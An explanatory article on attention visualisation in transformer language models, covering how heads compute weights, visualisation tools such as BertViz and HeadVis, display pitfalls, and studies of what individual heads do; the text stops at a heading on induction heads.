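# Attention visualisation for transformer models, and its limits for locating the components behind an output

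## How an attention head computes, and what an attention map records

Attention visualisation is a way to inspect a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer contains many small units called attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes a set of weights over the positions in that text, and a visualisation tool draws those weights as lines between words or as a shaded grid. Since transformers appeared in 2017, researchers have used these drawings to form hypotheses about what individual heads do, and sometimes to explain why a model gave a particular output. Those explanations are less reliable than the drawings make them look, largely because of the arithmetic a head performs.

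*The Illustrated Transformer*, a tutorial on the architecture, introduces attention with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." Here "it" refers to the animal. When two expressions refer to the same thing, linguists call this coreference, and they call the earlier expression the antecedent of the later one. If the last word were "wide", the antecedent would be the street. This matters for translation into French, where "it" becomes "il" for "animal", which is masculine, and "elle" for "rue", which is feminine. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, reported that a transformer translated a pair of sentences of this kind correctly. The post also showed the weights of one of the model's eight heads in the step from the fifth layer to the sixth. At the word "it", the relative weight on the two nouns changed with the meaning,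 and Uszkoreit wrote that this "sheds some light on how the network made the decision".

The picture shows that one head, at the word "it", gave a large weight to the noun that a human reader would pick. The picture alone is not enough to tell whether the model would have chosen the wrong French pronoun without that head. In a newer example, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, found a head in the language model Qwen3-1.7B that links "her" to Mary and "he" to John in "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The head looks like the part of the model that works out pronouns, but Dang and colleagues think it may play no direct role when the model predicts the next pronoun.

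### The vector at each position

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and the model keeps one vector per position from then on. The original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used 512 numbers per vector. Large models now use many thousands.

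The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrite the vector at a position. They compute something and add the result to it. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $o_i^h$ is the output of head $h$ there, one layer does this:

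$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h o_i^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the initial token vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added at that position. A component in a later layer can use an earlier layer's result only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally.

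An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result, and multiplies by another matrix. It does this separately at each position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as carrying information across positions and MLPs as processing it within each position. An attention map does not record what the MLPs compute.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function, defined below, turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since every component only adds to the residual stream, a logit is a sum with one term per head, one per MLP and one for the initial token vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues,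 2024) gives this decomposition. The terms capture only direct effects, but a head can also change the output indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLPs receive. Real models also use layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block (after each block, in the original design), so the size of one term depends somewhat on all the others.

### One head, step by step

A head works from three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which stay the same at every position and for every input. With them it computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream:

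$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query belongs to the position that is collecting information, and the key to a position that might supply it. The head compares the two with a dot product, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, and divides by the square root of their length $d_k$ (64 in the original transformer):

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

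The softmax function then converts the scores for position $i$ into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Suppose a 64-dimensional query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of three positions. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which form one row of the attention map. Without the scaling by 8, the first position would have received 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because dot products between vectors with many dimensions tend to be large. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where the gradients, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters, become extremely small.

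The weights in a row are never negative and always add up to 1. A head must therefore assign the full weight even when the text contains nothing useful for it to collect. In that case, it often puts the weight on a position that contributes almost nothing to its output, called an attention sink.

So far the head has only worked out proportions. It now mixes the value vectors in those proportions and passes the mixture through a further matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

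$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = z_i W_O$$

If the three value vectors in this example are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the mixture is (0.76, 0.33). If all three were zero, the mixture would be zero too, but the row of the attention map would still be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As its last step at position $i$, the head adds its output $o_i$ to the residual stream.

Vaswani and colleagues write the weighting and mixing for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

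$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The output projection can be described as one large matrix applied to the concatenated results of all heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that letting each head use its own block of the matrix and adding up the results gives exactly the same answer. The second description makes it easier to study heads individually because it gives each head its own output. It also isolates what a head adds from a single position $j$, which we call the contribution of position $j$. This is the attention weight times the projected value vector, $a_{ij} v_j W_O$.

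A contribution thus has two factors, and different matrices produce them. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions a head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment on small transformers without MLPs, in which they run the model once, save every attention map, and run it again with the saved maps held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, but that function also depends on the value and output matrices, which the saved maps do not record.

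In newer models such as the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, several heads share one set of key and value matrices, as Dang and colleagues explain. Each head keeps its own queries, so it still has its own map. The gate that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* matters more for reading maps. In the gate's simplest form, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for each head at each position and multiplies the head's mixture by it. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which adopts such a gate, notes that it leaves the softmax weights unchanged and only sets how strongly the head contributes. With the gate at 0.01, a head adds a hundredth of what it would add with the gate fully open, even if its map shows a clear pattern.

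### What the map keeps

An attention map is the table of weights $a_{ij}$ for one head on one input, with a row for each collecting position and a column for each position it might collect from. For a sentence of ten tokens, the table has 100 entries. BERT-base, an early language model, has 144 heads, so it produces 14,400 weights for the same sentence.

| Quantity | In the attention map? |
|---|---|
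| Query and key vectors | No |
| Scores before the softmax | Only the differences within a row |
| Attention weights | Yes |
| Value vectors | No |
| Contributions, after the output projection | No |
| Gate, in models that have one | No |
| Residual stream before and after the head | No |
| MLP outputs and logits | No |

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same row of the attention map as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A reader can work out from the map that one score exceeded another by 1, but not whether either was high.

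Some tools show more than the attention weights. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presents a tool whose most detailed view shows the query, the keys, their products and the softmax. The view does not show the value vectors, which Vig lists as future work, or any later step leading to the output.

### Looking both ways, or only back

The model in Uszkoreit's post has an encoder, which takes in the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the French one token at a time. The picture of "it" comes from the encoder, where every position can attend to every other. BERT has only an encoder, so its maps can have weight anywhere in the table. GPT-2, like most language models that generate text, has only a decoder, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

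A decoder stops each position from attending to later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If the row in the worked example belonged to the second of three positions in a decoder, the scores would be 2, 1 and minus infinity, and the weights 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The nonzero weights in the map therefore form a triangle, and its top row is always a single 1 because the first position can attend only to itself.

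This affects what a reader can expect to find for a pronoun. In the animal sentence, the deciding word "tired" comes after "it". An encoder can use "tired" at the position of "it", but a decoder cannot. The versions with "tired" and "wide" are identical up to and including "it", so a decoder computes the same vectors and weights for both up to that point. If GPT-2 does resolve what "it" refers to, it does so at "tired" or later, and the row for "it" will not show this. The clue comes sooner in Vig's example for GPT-2, where "The doctor asked the nurse a question" is followed by "She" or "He". The pronoun itself differs, and one head attends strongly to "nurse" from "She" and more to "doctor" from "He".

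A head's depth also limits what it can use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* observes that a head in the third layer can use only what the first two layers have left at earlier positions, even though later layers compute more there. The vectors it reads are already blends, so the one at "animal" holds more than the word "animal".

### What makes a component responsible

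In this report, a layer, head or position is a responsible component if altering it changes a stated output, relative to a stated comparison. In the translation example, the output might be a logit difference, that is, the score for "il" minus the score for "elle" at the point where the model chooses the pronoun. The comparison might be the version of the sentence with "wide". The definition also depends on how the component is altered, because deleting a head's output and replacing it with another output can have different effects.

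The components found to be responsible for an output depend on the prompt used for comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask which parts of a model lead it to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with an Italian version locates the parts that hold the language of the text, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. A head could be responsible under one of these comparisons and irrelevant under the others, so "the head responsible for Rome" is an incomplete description without the comparison.

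An attention map is an observation, recorded while the model runs as usual. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and record what happens to the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention maps as observations that are useful for forming hypotheses but insufficient to show that a pattern drives behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same division using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The first question is whether A goes together with B, which observation can answer. The second is whether changing A changes B, which intervention can answer. The third is whether changing A would have changed B in one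 particular case.

Their objection to purely observational evidence also applies to the pronoun, because the map can't rule out that the head has no effect on the translation. Suppose an earlier layer of the translation model has already resolved "it" to the animal and added that information to the residual stream. The head in the picture could then attend to "animal" because of that information, while the decoder produces "il" because the same information reaches it by another route. The attention weight and the translation would change together whenever someone swapped "tired" for "wide", but removing the head would make no difference to the translation.

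Researchers often use two interventions, ablation and activation patching, and measure what changes. Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces a component's activation (the numbers it produces) with its value from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts activation patching for non-experts, gives the example of inserting an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer moves towards "Paris". Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) warn in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that even a clear effect measured for one head on its own may not hold once another head changes.

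For the animal sentence, a patching test would insert the head's output at "it" from the run with "wide" into the run with "tired" and check whether "elle" becomes more likely relative to "il". Uszkoreit's post shows the weights and the correct translations but includes no such test to connect them.

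## The tools that draw attention maps

Drawings like the one in Uszkoreit's post are older than the transformer. Neural translation systems of around 2015 used attention, but with a single set of weights for each word they produced. Researchers displayed those weights as a heatmap, a grid with the source sentence along one side, the translation along the other, and each cell shaded grey according to its weight. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, cites Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio among the early examples. In an English–French heatmap, the largest weights mostly form a diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. Where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", the diagonal runs backwards for three words. Anyone who knew both languages could check the heatmap, which probably helped give attention its reputation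 for being interpretable.

Other tools from 2017 and 2018 drew the attention weights as lines between two columns of words. Some also let users change the weights, which Vig lists as future work for a later tool.

Transformers have several attention heads in every layer, so a single heatmap was no longer enough. In 2017, Llion Jones, who co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, built a viewer that overlays the heads of one layer. It became part of the software library Tensor2Tensor.

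### BertViz and its three views

Vig's tool, BertViz, adapts Jones's viewer from encoder-decoder models to BERT and GPT-2. It also adds two views.

The head view was already in Jones's viewer. It uses only the tokens and the attention weights, without further computation. The left-hand column lists the tokens at the positions that attend, and the right-hand column lists the tokens at the positions they attend to. Lines connect the two columns, and each line's colour shows the head while its thickness shows the weight. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a token to see only its row of the map. Because BERT can take two sentences at once, the view also has a filter for lines that run from one sentence to the other.

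This view is useful for following up a guess about one head. In GPT-2, Vig found the head in the doctor-and-nurse example, a head in which each word attends to the word before it, and others that pick out list items or acronyms.

According to the BertViz documentation, the head view works with any standard transformer whose code returns the attention weights in the right format, because it needs only those weights and the tokens. For a translation model, the user can choose between the encoder's maps, the decoder's maps and the cross-attention maps, which run from positions in the translation to positions in the source. The cross-attention maps succeed the 2015 heatmap, but there is one for every head in every decoder layer.

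The model view draws every head at once for the same input, in a table of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The thumbnails are too small to read the words, but the line patterns often show which heads are worth enlarging. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect the two sentences should matter for this task, and they stand out because their lines form a cross-hatch. Layer 3, head 0 of BERT is one such head (BertViz counts from zero). This is a good way to choose candidates, though Vig did not test whether BERT needs that head to detect paraphrases.

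The neuron view goes one step further back, to the queries and keys. Here the user selects a token, and the view lays out the calculation of its row from left to right:

- the query vector of the selected token, 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, with blue for positive values, orange for negative ones and stronger colour for larger ones
- the key vector of every token it could attend to
- the products of the query and each key, number by number, before adding up
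- the dot product
- the attention weight after scaling and softmax

The third column is the useful one because it shows which of the 64 entries ("neurons" in Vig's terms) raise or lower a score. Vig used it on layer 1, head 10 of GPT-2 small, where the attention weight falls steadily the further back a token is, so the head acts like a context window without a sharp cutoff.

Vig noticed that this head's query vectors were almost the same at every position except the first, so the weights seemed to depend little on the text's content. Vig also noticed that the product of query and key shrank with distance in only a few of the 64 entries, and that those entries appeared to produce most of the pattern.

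A short calculation shows how this can work. If every position has the same query $q$, the score $s_{ij}$ no longer depends on $i$, only on the key at position $j$. Suppose that the keys make this score rise by a fixed amount $\lambda$ from each position to the next. Then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\lambda j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\lambda m}} \propto e^{-\lambda (i-j)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, each step back multiplies the weight by about 0.61, so a token five steps back gets about 8% of the current token's weight. The head doesn't need to calculate distances, because it gives more weight to later positions and the current position is always the latest one a decoder can attend to.

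Vig suggested that changing the relevant entries could control how quickly the attention fades, so that a model might use a longer window for a scientific text than for a children's story. Changing them would also test the explanation, but neither of Vig's two papers on the tool includes this experiment.

The head view in Vig's paper shows the same head, and Vig describes its attention as spread "roughly evenly" over the previous words. Both descriptions are fair readings of the pictures, because gradual differences between weights are easy to miss when they are drawn as the thickness of a dozen thin lines.

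### From one sentence to a whole dataset

All three BertViz views show one input at a time. A user who sees a head link a verb to its object has to type in more sentences to find out whether the head does so regularly. Several later tools were designed to reduce this work.

exBERT added a search. The user picks a token in a sentence, and the tool finds the tokens with the most similar vectors in an annotated corpus, along with labels such as their part of speech. If nearly all the matches are verbs, the vector at that position probably holds information about being a verb. Dodrio puts a head's attention next to the grammatical structure of the sentence and the similarity in meaning between its words, so that a user can look for heads that track one or the other.

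AttentionViz mostly shows many inputs together instead of individual sentences. It plots one head's queries and keys from these inputs as points in a shared scatter plot, where a query should lie near the keys it attends to. Queries and keys often occupy different regions of the space, but adding the same vector to every key can bring them together. This changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the attention weights after the softmax stay the same.

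In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) call this kind of joint embedding the closest relative of their tool, built at the AI company Anthropic. HeadVis starts with a scatter plot of all the heads in a model. The user chooses what the axes measure, and the heads at the extremes are often the interpretable ones. Clicking on a head brings up passages, drawn from a large dataset, in which the head attends strongly. HeadVis colours each token in these passages by the largest weight that the token gives to any position, rather than drawing a full attention map. Hovering over a token shows where its weight goes.

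HeadVis also has a successor to the neuron view. The 64 entries of a query rarely mean anything individually, so Luger and colleagues use features, which are learned directions in the model's vectors that tend to stand for something recognisable. In one poem, a head of Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". HeadVis splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features. The largest contribution comes from a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. HeadVis separately breaks down what the head moves, which BertViz leaves out. Here the head copies the line break, making the model more likely to predict a new line next.

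Luger and colleagues' work on another head shows why the dataset matters. In an earlier study, the head helped the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also attends between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the pieces of a year, such as from "776" to "1". The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head does three unrelated jobs.

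The dataset examples did not give an exact rule for the years. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature breakdown had suggested a cut-off.

### What still works in 2026

BertViz is still usable, though its development has slowed. piwheels' *bertviz* lists five releases between February 2021 and April 2022, ending with version 1.4.0. The next, 1.4.1, came out in June 2025, according to DepScope's *bertviz*, and was still the latest in October 2026. The head and model views support most models in Hugging Face's library. The neuron view supports only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, because it needs queries and keys that the library does not return. Vig had to modify each model's code to get them. BertViz can therefore show a current model's attention weights, but not how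 the queries and keys produced them.

TransformerLens is the more active project. It is a library that runs a language model and lets the user save, edit or replace almost any number inside it, including the attention weights. The user can draw an attention map and then run the kind of patching test missing from Uszkoreit's post. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the April 2026 release, Larson (2026) explains that earlier versions had to rebuild every type of model inside the library, so support for new models lagged. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original Hugging Face code and supports about 9,000 models. Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026 and plans to remove the older loading method in the next major version.

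TransformerLens draws little itself. Its *Main Demo Notebook* uses CircuitsVis to show all the attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2. TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis*, a collection of interactive graphics by Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, works in Python notebooks and on web pages. Its graphics take tokens and numbers as input, so they can display a new model's attention without new drawing code, as long as other software can extract the attention weights.

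A newer tool, pattern-lens, uses TransformerLens to save the attention maps for a file of prompts and shows them side by side, filtered by model, layer, head or prompt. It can also draw figures calculated from the maps, so a user can compare many heads by a summary number before looking at any one in detail.

| Tool | What it adds | Models | Latest known release |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Lines for one layer, thumbnails for all heads, queries and keys for one head | Most Hugging Face models; neuron view for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa | June 2025 |
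| TransformerLens | Access to weights and other internal values, with the means to change them | More than 9,000, in over 50 families | 3.0 in April 2026, with further families since |
| HeadVis | Behaviour of a head over a dataset, with feature breakdowns | Demos for Gemma 3 1B and part of Claude Haiku 3.5; others need a custom backend | May 2026 |

The open version of HeadVis includes the interface but not the programs that supply its data. Luger and colleagues suggest having Claude write those for a new model. The open version also leaves out two functions they used in their research. One lets users enter their own sentence, and the other ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens.

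Some researchers have started to draw other units in place of heads. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, now shows graphs with learned attention features from a method called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Such a method might split the line-width head into three units with one job each. Luger and colleagues point out that it can also split a single behaviour, such as copying, into many features.

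### How display choices change the picture

Most tools simplify the maps before drawing them, and the simplification can create a pattern or remove one.

Averaging the heads of a layer is the most drastic choice. Suppose one of twelve heads gives the antecedent of a pronoun a weight of 0.9, while the other eleven give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.08, which is easy to overlook in a short sentence. Averaging can also produce a pattern that no head has. If one head puts 0.9 on the first of three tokens and another puts 0.9 on the third, their average shows attention split between the two. Jones's viewer avoids this by overlaying the heads in different colours, but twelve sets of lines are hard to tell apart.

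Merging word pieces makes a map easier to read, because readers see whole words instead of the tokens the model processes. A common method adds up the weights going to a word's pieces and averages the weights coming from them. In the head that links "ability" to "interpret", for example, "ability" might give 0.8 to "interpret", 0.05 to itself and 0.15 to earlier words, while "interpret" gives 0.1 to itself and 0.9 to earlier words. After merging, "interpretability" gives 0.475 to itself and 0.525 to earlier words. The 0.8 link, the strongest to any single token, now appears as part of the word's attention to itself, which most readers would skip.

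Hiding special tokens has the opposite effect and can make an inactive head look active. BERT adds markers at the start of its input and after each sentence, and in GPT-2 the first token often takes most of the attention. If a row gives 0.90 to such a token and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to three ordinary words, a tool that hides the token and rescales the rest will show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The head then appears to attend strongly to one word, although all three words together received only a tenth of its attention. Without rescaling, the row looks almost blank, which is more accurate.

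Colour scales can make attention maps misleading. The weights in a row add up to 1, so in an encoder the average weight is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.001 for 1,000. On a fixed scale, maps of long texts are nearly white. Rescaling each map to its own maximum makes the pattern visible, but then a weight of 0.02 in one map can have the same colour as 0.9 in another. Average weights also vary within a single decoder map, where the average nonzero weight is 0.5 in the second row and 0.01 in the hundredth, so the top-left corner tends to be dark whatever the head does.

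The choice of sentence probably matters more than any of these, because no setting in the tool can correct for it. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd" in the same passage, even though Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This counts against the natural conclusion from the first pair, that the head links basketball teams to their players.

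This made Luger and colleagues suspect that the head attends to the item that does not belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all are in one country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This is strong evidence for the pattern, which is the opposite of what one would first guess. But they think it is only part of what the head does, and many passages from their dataset don't clearly fit it.

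### Too many weights to draw

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every input produces 144 maps. The size of each map grows with the square of the input length:

| Tokens | Weights per map | Weights in all 144 maps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 14,400 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.44 million |
| 1,024 (GPT-2's limit) | 1.05 million | 151 million |

Nearly half of these weights are zero, because tokens in a decoder cannot attend to later tokens. A program that stores the full tables still needs about 600 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Screen resolution is a tighter limit. On a display 1,080 pixels high, a grid of 12 by 12 square maps leaves at most 90 by 90 pixels for each map, so each pixel represents about 130 weights. At 100,000 tokens, a length not unusual for current models, one map has ten billion weights and takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

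People usually look at short inputs and a selection of heads. The model views in Vig's two papers show 24 of BERT's 144 heads and 36 of GPT-2's. BertViz can run slowly on long texts, and its documentation recommends displaying fewer layers. HeadVis partly avoids this problem by giving each token one colour, but Luger and colleagues still list long contexts as future work and note that researchers have studied long-range heads less than other heads. Most of what people have learned from attention maps therefore comes from short texts.

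Models increasingly run without storing these tables. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention, which the company's library calls "eager", builds the full matrix in memory and slows the model down. Faster methods such as FlashAttention use a fused kernel, a single program that combines the steps and works through the keys in small blocks. The example from the previous section, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), shows how this avoids storing the full matrix. Suppose the first block holds two positions. The kernel adds their exponentials, 7.39 and 2.72, to get 10.11, and adds their value vectors multiplied by those exponentials to get (7.39, 2.72). The third position raises the totals to 11.11 and (8.39, 3.72). Dividing (8.39, 3.72) by 11.11 gives (0.76, 0.33), the same mixture as before.

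The kernel has produced the head's result without ever storing the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It couldn't have known them while it was working on the first block, because they depend on a total that was not yet complete. (Real kernels also rescale the exponentials as they go, to keep the numbers from becoming too large.)

Attention weights may be unavailable to a visualisation tool. Hugging Face's library normally uses PyTorch's built-in attention function, known as SDPA, which chooses a fast method for the hardware. *Add support for sdpa*, a 2024 change to the library, came with a note that SDPA could not return attention weights and that the library would fall back to the slower eager code. In some versions, users instead received a list of empty entries and had to select eager attention themselves. BertViz's sample code requests the weights without choosing a method, so users may run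 into this problem. According to its documentation on supported architectures, TransformerLens uses eager attention so that it can return the weights.

Eager attention performs the same calculation as the fast methods, apart from small rounding differences, so switching to it does not make the map wrong. But it uses the memory that the fast methods save, so an input that the model handles easily in normal use may be too long to inspect in full. A tool could avoid this problem by saving only the queries and keys and calculating a row of weights when the user selects a token. For 100,000 tokens, one row has 100,000 weights, while the full map has ten billion.

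Newer models share keys and values between heads to save memory. This causes less trouble for the visualisations, since each head still has its own map. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each with 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. The head and model views can treat the resulting 512 maps like any others. A neuron view would show the same keys for all four heads that share a set. Changing one entry of a key, as Vig proposed for the distance-decay head, would alter four maps at once, so the effect on the output would no longer come from a single head.

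Some recent language models don't use softmax attention. Mamba-2 passes information along the text through a running state, but the same calculation can be written as a table with a row and column for each position. TransformerLens can compute this table as an "effective attention" matrix. The matrix looks like an attention map and can be used in a similar way to study which earlier positions matter to a later one. However, its entries can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that a position received half of the attention.

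## Head roles found by reading attention maps

To check a role that a head seems to have on an attention map, researchers test the head on thousands of words for which they know the right answer. They then compare its accuracy with that of a much simpler rule.

### Grammar in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this for all 144 heads of BERT. For each word, they treated the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. For example, if a head's attention weights from "letter" in "She opened the letter" are 0.5 to "opened", 0.3 to "the" and 0.2 to "She", its prediction for "letter" is "opened". They ignored BERT's special markers, though they report that this made little difference for most heads.

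The correct answers came from Wall Street Journal articles with grammatical annotations, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "opened the letter", "letter" depends on "opened" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "letter" as its determiner. A head's accuracy for direct objects is the percentage of direct objects for which it predicts the right verb. Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads could predict the object from the verb.

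A head can score high accuracy on a grammatical relation just by attending to a fixed position. In "stock market", the first word depends on the second, and most nouns that modify another noun come directly before it, so a head that always attends to the next word would score well on noun modifiers. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word a set number of places to the left or right, using the best offset for each relation. For direct objects, the best offset is two places to the left, which finds the verb in "opened the letter" but not in "opened the old letter".

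| Relation | Example | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the → letter | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | letter → opened | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary | was → opened | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive | bank's → profits | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Verb particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Subject | She → opened | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
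| Noun modifier | stock → market | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

BERT's training involved no grammatical labels, so the results for determiners and direct objects are striking. But for noun modifiers, the best head beats always picking the next word by only 0.2 points. Verb particles have the highest accuracy in the table, but the offset rule already gets 91.4% of them right. No single head performs well on grammatical relations overall. The best one finds the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word.

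The figure for possessives would have been lower under stricter scoring. In "the bank's profits", the annotators link "bank" to "profits", while head 7-6 attends from "'s" to "profits". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which seems fair.

The accuracy also depends only on which word has the largest weight, so 0.34 against 0.33 counts as much as 0.95 against 0.01. And it covers only the words in the relation. Direct objects usually attend to their verbs in head 8-10, but the score would be the same if every other word attended to a verb too. Words other than nouns mostly attend to BERT's separator marker in this head, which supports the narrower description. Small gains are weak evidence in any case, because each row shows the best of 144 heads.

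To see what the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which word each word depends on. It used the attention weights of all the heads and a vector for each of the two words, and its prediction was correct for 77% of words. The maps therefore contain a good deal of English syntax, spread over many heads. However, the classifier learned how to combine the attention weights from labelled sentences, and BERT may not combine them in this way.

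Position and syntax remain hard to separate, even with more careful statistics. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested every BERT head for each role separately, on four tasks, so one head could have several roles. On average, 70.9% of the heads that passed as syntactic also passed as local, meaning they attend to nearby words. Subject heads often overlapped with next-word heads, and object heads with previous-word heads.

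### Roles in a translation model

A head can be accurate on grammar without the model needing it. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, therefore combined head roles with measures of importance. They studied models that translate from English into Russian, German and French, with 48 encoder heads in six layers of eight. Their roles were:

- **Positional:** the head's largest weight goes to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was the previous or the next token.
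- **Syntactic:** the largest weight goes to a token in a particular grammatical relation, with an accuracy at least 10% higher than the most common relative position would give.
- **Rare words:** the head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

An automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for attending from objects to verbs reached 84%, compared with 46% for the baseline. The best head for attending from nouns to their adjectives reached 81%, compared with 80% for the baseline. BERT showed much the same contrast.

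The training data also mattered. The best head for attending from verbs to subjects reached 77% in the subtitle model but 45% in a model trained on standard WMT translation data. Voita and colleagues suspect that subtitles require more attention to the subject because they have many more first- and second-person subjects.

Voita and colleagues call a head "confident" if its largest attention weight is high on average. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to test whether confident heads matter more. This method divides the highest logit among the numbers that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one added. Repeating this backwards through the network gives each head a share of the output. This share depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so it can differ from the importance that the attention map suggests.

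Confidence and relevance mostly agreed. The positional heads, whose largest weights averaged more than 0.8, tended to be both the most confident and the most relevant. The clear exception was the rare-word head, which was by far the most relevant head in the first layer but had low confidence. Someone who picks heads by how sharp their maps look would probably have missed it. In the subtitle model, this head attended most to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that had a reasonably rare one, and to one of the two rarest in 83%.

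Voita and colleagues then removed heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate and continuing training with a penalty on open gates, which closed the gates of the heads that mattered least. On the English–Russian WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation out of 100, by only 0.15 from about 30. On subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Heads with clear positional and syntactic roles were removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had every role.

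This is better evidence for the roles than accuracy alone, but it shows less about the original model than it seems to. The encoder kept training while heads were removed, so the remaining heads could take over some of the removed heads' work. Voita and colleagues saw signs of this. As the number of heads fell, some positional heads began to track syntax as well. The experiment shows that an encoder can work with ten heads once it has adapted, but the other 38 may still have been useful before they were removed.

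### Induction heads

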